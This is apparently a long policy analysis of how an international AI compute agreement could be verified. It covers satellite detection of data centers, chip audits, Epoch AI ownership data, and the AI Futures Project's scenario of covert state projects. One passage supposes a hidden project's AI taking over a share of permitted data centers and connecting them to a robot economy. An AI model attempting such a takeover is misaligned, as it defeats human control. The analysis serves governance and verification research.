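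This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment that hiding 100,000 chips is difficult but not impossible. However, Teague and colleagues think a state is comparatively unlikely to choose the seabed, because it would be easier to put a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building. They didn't test the detection of those sites in the same detail, so their findings are weak evidence about the hidden facilities inspectors are most likely to face.

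### A factor of 625

The floor that Koopmanschap and Barten give for unconcealed facilities, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, is 625 times MIRI's registration line of 16.

That factor somewhat overstates the problem, because a cluster just above the threshold would need years to complete a prohibited run. It is more useful to compare against the number of chips that could complete one in 100 days. The table uses the earlier estimates for H100s at 40% utilization.

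| Proposal | H100s for a prohibited run in 100 days | Compared with the 10,000 floor | Smallest cluster to register or license | Compared with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 290 | 34 times smaller | 16 | 625 times smaller |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 3.4 times smaller | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 290,000 | 29 times larger | 100 | 100 times smaller |
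| Aguirre | 290,000 | 29 times larger | 1,000 | 10 times smaller |

Under the two strictest limits, a violator could finish a prohibited run within 100 days at a site well below the floor. Under the two most permissive limits, the site would be far above the floor, and searchers would have a good chance of finding it if the owner didn't hide it. The proposal by Miotti and colleagues also forbids clusters above 10,000 H100s, which happens to be the floor.

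The permissive proposals would not keep this advantage for long. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run that takes 290,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, at which the same drop would take roughly five years at the slow end and two at the fast end. A limit that searchers can enforce when an agreement starts could therefore become unenforceable while the agreement is still in force.

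MIRI chose 16 partly to spare private owners. It also wanted to prevent violators from networking unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model, as it explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. It did not choose 16 because it believed satellites could find clusters that small, and it concedes that a ban isn't necessarily enforceable. A low registration line doesn't help inspectors find an undeclared cluster of 300 chips, but it makes the cluster a violation as soon as anyone finds it, so inspectors don't have to prove what the chips were computing.

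### How firm the 10,000 figure is

The 10 MW floor comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer. He tested an automated classifier of satellite images, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say this shows that detection is possible above 10 MW, but not that it is impossible below. More effort or better sensors might lower the floor.

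The underlying quantity is also electrical power, and the number of chips a given amount can run depends on the type of chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so a 10 MW facility would hold about 7,700 of them rather than 10,000. With the chips projected for Google's fifth Omaha building, it could hold the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

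Real searches have also been less encouraging than the classifier test. Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI, which catalogs large data centers from public sources, acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases. It adds that many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. These sites can be ten times the size of the supposed floor, and their owners may not have tried to hide them. But Epoch AI looks for the largest sites, so the sites it misses are not evidence of what a broader search would miss.

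Intelligence agencies could do better, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that open research may not reflect what those agencies can do. An agency can recruit informants, intercept messages and look at bank records. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), financial investigators are well suited to finding a buyer who splits chip purchases into small orders, since they already catch people who split bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. The same paper argues that no conventional intelligence tool would defeat a determined state by itself, but that several together could restore the ability to expose covert projects. This is a reason to doubt that 10,000 is a hard limit, but it isn't evidence for a lower number, because nobody has published how often agencies find such facilities.

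### Searching once, at the start

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, search is needed only when the agreement begins. Hidden facilities could then contain only chips made before tracking started, so searchers would have a fixed number of them to account for. Controlling new chips would therefore make the search easier, even though the two are separate tasks.

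Detection depends on the limit staying where it was at the start. Suppose an agreement prohibits runs above 10^25 FLOP, and searchers look only for clusters that could complete one in 100 days, which takes about 2,900 H100s. They would have no reason to look for a cluster of 400. But if the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of three each year, about 320 chips would be enough after two years. The cluster of 400 would then be dangerous even with no added chips, and searchers would have to start again, looking for smaller sites.

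MIRI's low registration line of 16 chips gives some protection against this. That is about one eighteenth of the 290 chips that could complete a run at MIRI's current prohibited level in 100 days. At the same rate of progress, a cluster of 16 could not match what 290 can do now for a little over two and a half years. Until then, a search that found every unregistered cluster would also find the ones that were going to become dangerous. But the search would have to find sites hundreds of times smaller than the 10,000-chip floor.

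Searching at the start also means looking for facilities that already exist. As Teague and colleagues point out, satellites can't catch a cable being laid if the work was finished before verification began. A government that expected to sign an agreement could complete its site before anyone had the right to inspect it. Analysts could still search archived satellite images and ship-tracking records, but for a small facility in an existing building, those archives might show no construction.

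## The case for tracing chips instead of searching for buildings

A small facility in an existing building may leave no trace in satellite archives, but its chips still came from one of a few factories. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that verifiers should therefore start at the factory, account for every AI chip, and search for suspicious buildings only as a supplement. They give their reasons in "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

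### Why chips and not buildings

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier can find the buildings that matter. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal it. They expect that a state could hide such a site if it already had the chips. A state that needed 100,000 chips might also split them among several sites that train one model together. They think building searches may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten give a lower minimum of 10,000 chips for unconcealed sites. The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart have a determined state in mind.

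They also argue that chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and AI used less than 20% of their power in 2024, though the share has probably grown since. Inspections of every data center above 5 MW would extend to buildings that run classified government networks, and many governments would refuse. Inspectors who were let in would still be looking for AI chips.

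Finally, few companies can make these chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced plants need. Inspectors could plausibly watch all of these companies.

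A reliable count of chips also limits how many chips a hidden site could hold. If auditors can account for all but 2,000 of a country's chips, that country cannot have a hidden site with 10,000. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the searchers may have missed something.

Scher and Thiergart still recommend doing both. Their claim is that verification shouldn't depend mainly on finding secret data centers.

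### How the count would work

An audit would compare several sets of records and then check them against the hardware:

1. **Production records.** Auditors establish how many chips each plant made. They can check the figure against deliveries of memory, since every chip of a given model carries the same amount.
2. **Sales records.** They follow each chip from its designer through server assemblers and distributors to a final owner.
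3. **Declared inventories.** Owners register how many chips they have and where, and update the register when they sell or move any.
4. **Physical counts.** Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. Cameras can watch the chips between visits.
5. **The remainder.** Auditors start with the number of chips made and subtract those destroyed, those in warehouses or in transit, and those confirmed at declared sites. What is left is unaccounted for.

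Sampling makes the physical count practical. Suppose an owner declares a million chips but 10,000 of them, or 1%, are missing. If inspectors check n of the declared chips at random, the chance that all n are present is about 0.99^n, so roughly 300 checks give them a 95% chance of detecting that chips are missing. If only 290 are missing, they need about 10,300 checks, which is still feasible.

This calculation assumes that inspectors can tell which chip they are looking at. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites reporting that smugglers have deceived inspectors on announced visits by putting false identification on servers. Physical counts therefore need surprise visits and a check on the chip itself, not just its label. H100s contain a secret cryptographic key that might be used for this check, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key is safe from a capable state.

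Technology might eventually replace some of the visits. A server at a known location can send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its key. Scher and Thiergart think new chips secure enough for this are at least two years away. A tamper-proof module fitted next to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. But somebody has to fit it by hand, so it only helps with chips that inspectors have already found.

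### What the public figures add up to

Nobody has published a worldwide audit like this. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how much AI hardware each large company has acquired. Koopmanschap and Barten used it to estimate how many chips might be available for hidden facilities.

| Group | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips made | 20.2 | 100% |
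| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other known and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |

The last two rows add up to the roughly 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That figure is a judgment, not a calculation from the table. It is twice the upper end of MIRI's guess at how many would remain after verification.

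The unit also needs correcting, because Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total is about 20 million. It puts China's share at just over 5%, which also fits their figures.

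An inspector has to count physical chips, and the number of chips needed to supply a given amount of computing power varies widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with American export rules. Together they equal only 224,000 H100s. Google's newest chips are more powerful than H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be 400,000 of Google's chips or nearly 7 million H20s.

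The figures are also out of date, because the ownership data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. A remainder of 5% would then have grown from 1 million to 2 million.

Even for 2025, the data are too rough to establish a remainder of this size. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI corrected the ownership data on April 15, 2026, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group. The error had inflated that group by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They don't say which edition of the data they used, but if they copied the numbers before the correction, the 3.36 million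 in the table should be about 2.4 million.

Production estimates have moved by similar amounts. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after finding figures that Amazon had disclosed, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The interval for the chips Google designed for itself runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one company's own chips is larger than the supposed world remainder.

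### Why an untraced owner does not mean a hidden chip

Most of the "Other" group is probably ordinary businesses that Epoch AI hasn't examined individually. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, research laboratories, and national projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". The national projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Tesla, which Epoch AI's charts also put under "Other", told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

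Some chip owners appear untraced only because nobody has read their accounts. The FAQ still lists CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, as an example of an "Other" owner, but Epoch AI has since used the company's public filings to estimate that it had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An agreement would require owners like these to declare their chips, and most would have little reason not to.

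Part of the remainder may not be working hardware. Chips can take weeks or months to start running in a data center after Nvidia records their sale, and some spend that time with a server assembler. Epoch AI also doesn't deduct worn-out chips from its total. In other ways the total undercounts chips, because it leaves out smaller chipmakers and chip companies' unsold stock.

But an owner's name doesn't show where a chip is, either. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from revenue and average prices, then divides it among buyers by their estimated share of that revenue. Microsoft, for example, gets about 21%. These estimates don't track individual chips or include their locations. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the sites in Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers hold only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. The 15.7 million are therefore traced only to probable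 buyers, and an auditor would still have to find them.

Epoch AI assigns China's 1.12 million chips to Chinese companies as a group, without naming them. An American verifier couldn't treat these chips as accounted for, because the Chinese government could run a secret project on hardware that a Chinese company had bought lawfully.

Epoch AI's newer database of chip imports, summarized in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production records to estimate where the chips ended up. It places about 10% of AI computing power in China, nearly double the share in the ownership data. Smuggled chips may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. The database places 72% of computing power in the United States, so Chinese inspectors would have far more chips to check than American inspectors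 would.

### What the remainder could fill

On public evidence, a verifier couldn't rule out that a million H100-equivalents are hidden somewhere, though none of this shows that they are. The table gives the number of complete sites that remainders of different sizes could fill. The sites with 2,900 and 290 H100s could finish runs of 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, respectively, in 100 days.

| Unaccounted H100-equivalents | Sites of 10,000 | Sites of 2,900 | Sites of 290 | Clusters of 16 |
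|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 344 | 3,448 | 62,500 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 34 | 344 | 6,250 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 34 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 62 |

An accounting error that hardly matters under a permissive limit is serious under a strict one. Even if an audit reduced the number of unaccounted-for chips from a million to 10,000, those 10,000 would be enough for 34 separate violations of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, though far too few for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

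### Old chips and new ones

Tracing works much better for chips that haven't been made yet, because inspectors can register each one at the plant. For older chips, they would have to reconstruct years of sales from company files, and some of those chips have changed hands several times. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this would be difficult at first, since millions of chips already exist and they know of no central tracking. They hope that the small number of manufacturers, combined with legal duties to report, would make it possible to account for a significant fraction of existing chips, but the method has to account for nearly all of them.

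A violator needs a certain number of chips, so it doesn't help much that tracking new chips makes the old ones a smaller share of the total each year. The starting date matters more. At the current rate of growth, a nine-month delay would double the number of existing chips that auditors have to trace. If they lost track of the same percentage, the number of missing chips would also double. This is a good reason to start a register before governments have agreed on any limit.

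Trade records can help trace chips, but the process is slow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, it would amount to 80,000 to 107,000 chips. Comparing the records revealed a probable leak that neither country's records would have shown alone. But the records gave no address for the servers, and the analysis appeared in September 2026, almost nine months after the period it covered.

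### Purchases of transformers, chillers and network equipment

Chip records can show that hardware is missing without showing where it went. Purchases of supporting equipment might reveal an address, because transformers and chillers have to be delivered and installed. If a company orders 10 MW of cooling but declares no data center, there is reason to ask what the cooling is for. These purchases are less useful as evidence if many customers buy the same equipment for legitimate purposes.

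Orders for cooling equipment stop being unusual somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that large cooling towers and water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so relatively few customers order them. Smaller sites can buy the same equipment as hospitals and hotels. For a 0.1 MW site, the kind of packaged air conditioning found in 43% of American commercial buildings is enough.

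Transformers probably follow a similar pattern, although this is an inference from electrical loads, not a measurement. Customers choose a transformer to fit their load, so the order doesn't reveal what the electricity is for. At 10 MW, the other buyers are mostly factories, large campuses, cryptocurrency mines and declared data centers, and investigators could check them one by one. At 1 MW and below, ordinary commercial customers place the same orders.

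Network equipment is a more specific sign of AI training. A cluster of thousands of training chips needs fast switches and cables that a hotel would never buy. A cryptocurrency mine has little use for them either, since its machines can work separately. Epoch AI assumes that most of Nvidia's network products go into AI data centers. These sales are large enough to audit. In the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia earned about $20 billion of data center revenue from products other than computing hardware, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI, and most of that was probably network equipment. A buyer that declared 2,000 chips but bought switches for 10,000 would stand out.

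This evidence also weakens at smaller sizes. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's recent cabinets come already connected to each other. Epoch AI's figures for one large Texas site imply that each chip provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a cabinet provides about 180. Two cabinets would exceed the 290 needed for a 10^24 run in 100 days, and linking them would take very little extra equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 56 cabinets and a substantial network.

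Purchases of supporting equipment are useful leads for finding a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000, orders for networking equipment may still help, but orders for chillers and transformers are too common to stand out. At a few hundred, only the chip purchases are unusual.

### What a trial audit could settle

Without waiting for a treaty, one country could test how close auditors can get to accounting for every chip. Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom would be reasonable candidates, since Nvidia names them as the main sources of its "sovereign AI" sales. Auditors would compare manufacturers' shipments with owners' declarations, inspect a random sample of sites, and publish the number of chips they couldn't account for. They should report separate figures for chips sold before and after tracking began, because a combined figure would hide the weakness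 of the older records.

Suppose the country had 200,000 H100-equivalents. A remainder of 5% would be 10,000, enough for one site at the satellite floor or 34 sites that could each break MIRI's limit within 100 days. A remainder of 0.1% would be 200, too few for even one site to break that limit in 100 days. A 5% remainder would suggest that chip accounting can enforce only permissive limits, while a 0.1% remainder would make a limit of 10^24 look much more realistic.

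The organizers could also leave some known batches out of the declarations, perhaps one of 3,000 chips and one of 300, without telling the auditors. If the auditors missed the smaller batch in a cooperating country, they would be unlikely to find one that size in a country that wasn't cooperating. The trial should measure speed as well, since a year-long audit could account for every chip and still finish too late to stop a 100-day run.

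## The case that small hidden projects would lag too far to matter

Even a good audit would leave some chips unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, argues that an agreement can still work. A hidden project with a tiny share of the world's computing power would lag so far behind the declared projects that its owner would gain little from breaking the rules.

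The argument assumes the kind of agreement described in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. They put all known chips in data centers that both can audit. Permitted AI continues to improve under a shared ceiling, which the two governments raise together and, from the mid-2030s, hold at about the level of top human experts. Companies must publish their research, and most progress comes from adding chips, not better algorithms.

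### How many chips would escape

In a supplement on covert projects, the group considers a Chinese government that competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal. The group estimates, with 80% confidence, that it would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

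The table converts the group's figures using the scenario's total of about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. The conversions are approximate because the deal starts somewhat later, when the total would be larger.

| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
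| Median estimate of diverted chips | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

A reader brought up the median of 1.5 million in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open research questions from the same group. A member of the group replied that the figure doesn't yet account for detection. The 500,000 figure is the size assumed in one branch of the story, where China runs a hidden project. Both figures fall within the interval, but nobody in the exchange derived one from the other, so 500,000 shouldn't be read as what is left of 1.5 million after detection.

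Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler version in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In it, the two governments track 98.5% of chips and assume the other 1.5% are hidden, which is slightly worse than the high end of the interval. All of these numbers come from a model, and the group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

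None of these projects is small. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could exceed even the most permissive proposed limit in about two months. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a project could carry out a prohibited run, but claims that the run wouldn't matter much.

### Why half a million chips might not be enough

In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the hidden project has. No single company controls all of that, so it is more useful to compare the hidden project with one leading company. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group wrote that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

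One reader found the resulting delay hard to believe and asked why one year of work should take the hidden project more than ten. Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in the scenario in about 2031, a year after the deal would take effect. With a deal, the hidden project seemed to need until 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to build superintelligence.

A rough calculation could explain a delay of that length. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson reports Forethought's estimate that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the same relationship holds for smaller projects, one with 30 times less computing power is slower by a factor of 5^1.48, or about 11, so it would need about 11 years to do what a leading company could do in one. The table applies the same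 formula to other sizes, assuming that the factor of 30 describes the project with 500,000.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compared with a leading company | Years to do one year of its work |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 times less | 33 |
| 500,000 | 30 times less | 11 |
| 1.5 million | 10 times less | 5 |

If the factor of 30 describes the 1.5 million median instead, all three times roughly double. The difference between the group's two figures matters because a project that needs five years would finish well before the scenario ends the pause in 2040, while one that needs 11 would finish after.

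Meanwhile, the permitted projects would keep adding chips. Davidson calculates from the group's growth rates that total computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden project that stayed at 500,000 H100-equivalents would fall from one part in 400 of the world total to about one part in 4 million by 2040. Growth this fast depends on robots building factories and power plants, which may not happen, but much slower growth would still widen the gap.

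Davidson objects that this permitted hardware would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. He calculates that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 than it would without the extra chips, and about 600 times faster in 2040. Plan A makes hidden projects less important partly by permitting this hardware, which also makes a breakdown at the declared sites more dangerous.

### What could shorten the lag

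Plan A makes research public, so a hidden project would get nearly all of the world's algorithmic improvements by reading about them, but it couldn't copy chips that way. The group therefore wants regulators to slow algorithmic progress and let capabilities grow through hardware. One reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because governments would struggle to tell dangerous techniques from ordinary product improvements and would rarely risk a diplomatic crisis over them.

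Another reader worried that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the group answered a similar question about brain-like designs by saying that people have long thought about them without success, and that sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power appear to be rare. This is a reasonable argument that such a breakthrough is unlikely, but a single one would defeat the scheme, because a hidden project could use it too.

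The ceiling on permitted AI is a more predictable weakness. Once the governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, the declared projects add more copies of their systems but not more capable ones. The hidden project isn't bound by the ceiling, so it may be the only one trying to exceed it, even if it is decades behind in computing power.

The deal's timing also matters. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI systems can do all of a company's programming. A member of the group thinks that starting significantly earlier would be even better, and that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal started only once AI systems had reached that point. A hidden project would then begin with AI systems that could do much of its research.

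### Detection after the deal begins

The lag also gives investigators more time. If a search has a 10% chance of finding a project each year, independent of other years, it has a 69% chance of finding it within 11 years but only about a 3% chance during a 100-day run.

The group's best guess is that a hidden project would have a 10% chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being found, and that the deal would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. It also expects inspectors to monitor how people use the permitted AI systems, so a hidden project would have trouble using them for its own research.

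By 2040, the scenario's governments are very confident that no hidden project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can audit AI systems without exposing private data. Without these tools, the group is less sure, but still thinks someone would very likely have detected a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. The tools may not be invented. One member put the chance of such lie detectors at about two thirds if AI stops at the level of top human experts.

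### When the permitted side stands still

The argument from relative size works differently under an agreement that halts all AI development. Declared projects stop advancing, so a hidden project only needs to surpass the best system that existed when the halt began. MIRI's draft is an agreement of this kind, as is the proposal in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, in which AI researcher David Krueger argues for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

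A reader put a similar proposal to the AI Futures Project in the discussion of *AI 2040*. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the chip factories, and the machines needed to equip new factories. They would also break up the teams that know how to build them. The reader guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so nobody could restart the race quickly if the agreement later failed.

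A member of the group replied that a shutdown might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but under a shutdown it might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040 and come within a few years of fully automating AI research. Superintelligence could follow a few years later. The member didn't think the outcome was obvious.

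The concern is plausible because, with algorithms 100 times more efficient, a hidden project's 100,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 10 million running the old algorithms. If 500,000 H100-equivalents is one-thirtieth of what a leading company had before the deal, that company had 15 million. The hidden project would then nearly match the old frontier, and nobody else would have moved beyond it.

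The reader was less worried. They thought that if countries were determined enough to destroy the world's chip factories, probably no government would want to cheat, and few groups other than governments could hide 100,000 chips. They put the chance that espionage would expose such a project at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. They also understood that most chips fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that couldn't buy replacements.

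Another commenter disputed the claim about motives, arguing that if one country stops, the other can gain an advantage by going slightly further than is safe for the world, so both have a reason to cheat. Greater fear of AI would lead them to agree on a lower ceiling, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to exceed it. Someone answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. That is true, but an agreement that could rely on that wouldn't need much verification.

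A separate comment lists more practical reasons to expect the number of hidden chips to fall during a shutdown. Officials change their minds or leave, and their replacements may reveal the secret. Owners may be tempted to sell chips to a buyback program, and intelligence agencies have more time to search. These pressures work best against projects that last for years. Wear and staff turnover would do little to stop a violator that needed only one 100-day run.

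### A hidden project would still have to act

The same reader argued that secretly building a more capable AI wouldn't be enough to dominate other countries, because its owner would also need robots, factories, more chips and weapons. In a world without advanced chips and robotics, such an industrial program would stand out, and other governments could attack it. Under Plan A, the hidden AI could instead try to take over a few percent of the permitted data centers and connect them to an existing robot economy. A shutdown therefore makes a hidden project more likely to lead, but there would be fewer data centers and robots for its AI to seize.

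This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden military takeover, though the reader made an exception for an AI that could invent decisive weapons in a basement. It is weaker against harms that need little industry, such as a cyberattack or the unintended damage an uncontrolled system could do. Even in the favorable case, the other governments would find out only after the hidden project had built the system they meant to prevent.

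### How small a project detection must catch

Under Plan A, the group's own figures imply that verifiers could tolerate a hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents but should worry about one with 500,000, and worry more about one with 1.5 million. A project may split its total across several sites. If it were all at one site, any of these totals would be far above the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites start to work well on unconcealed facilities.

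Under a halt, the number keeps falling. As in the example of 100,000 chips above, suppose a hidden project becomes dangerous once it can do the work of 10 million H100-equivalents running the algorithms from the start of the halt.

| Improvement in algorithms since the halt | Hidden H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| 10 times | 1 million |
| 100 times | 100,000 |
| 1,000 times | 10,000 |
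| 10,000 times | 1,000 |

How fast the number falls depends on whether the halt also stops research. The group's member suggested an improvement of 10 to 100 times in ten years for a hidden project working alone, which is only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the number would reach 10,000 in a little over six years and 1,000 in a little over eight.

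Alexander accepts that this would eventually defeat any agreement between governments that don't trust each other, because once universities have enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would currently take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. A 100-fold improvement in algorithms would reduce that to 0.05 to 0.1%.

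Under MIRI's limit, verifiers would have to find much smaller projects from the start, because about 290 H100s could complete a prohibited run in 100 days. The project in the exchange has 100,000 chips, some 340 times as many. Part of the difference arises because MIRI deliberately set its limit below the level at which it expects danger. The rest is a disagreement about how much computing power a dangerous system needs. If the AI Futures Project is right, a halt could begin with verifiers who can find only large projects, as long as they improve faster than the algorithms do. If danger starts near MIRI's limit, verifiers would have to find sites of a few hundred chips from the first year.

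## What cooling equipment and heat reveal at each size

Satellite images are good enough to measure the power of the largest data centers when nobody is hiding them. The evidence that 10 MW is the smallest unhidden site a verifier could detect this way is much weaker.

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of smaller boxes along the walls. A substation, which brings in power from the grid, looks like a gray slab with metal boxes and cables on it, though in China it is often indoors.

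### From fans to megawatts

Because a data center's heat output roughly equals its power draw, the size of its cooling plant indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI estimates that power in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones.
2. Count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. This takes images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.
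3. Estimate the capacity of each unit from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Add up the units and divide by an overhead factor, because the plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the power of the computing equipment.
5. Multiply by 1.2 or 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the estimate. But the permit confirms only the cooling capacity. The catalog lists just 79 MW of computing equipment for each Omaha building, so the towers may have a lot of spare capacity or serve more than one building.

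Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity can be as low as half or as high as twice its model's estimate, but it has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's estimates were nearly perfect at the two sites where analysts learned the true capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

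Misidentifying equipment causes much bigger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

A twofold error matters only when a site is close to a limit. If a site's estimated power is 100 MW, the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 200 MW, enough for roughly 50,000 to 200,000 H100s. Any cluster in that range would violate the agreement that Miotti and colleagues propose, which bans clusters above 10,000 H100s. But Aguirre's limit of 100,000 falls within the range, so the estimate could not show whether the site is legal under that limit.

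### Measuring a site is easier than finding it

Most of Epoch AI's discoveries start with a tip from a company announcement, a news story, a database or social media. For example, after *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Searching by eye can therefore work within a county or a business park, at least for very large buildings of a familiar design.

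Epoch AI opened its catalog to the public in November 2025 with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now estimates that the catalog covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), about three times the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. Epoch AI recently counted 99 sites in the catalog, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The average site can draw about 159 MW, about 16 times the supposed 10 MW floor.

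The 46% isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and mostly covers sites in the United States. An intelligence agency searching for everything might find much more. But the catalog doesn't show how many sites an analyst could find from images alone, because Epoch's analysts usually knew roughly where to look.

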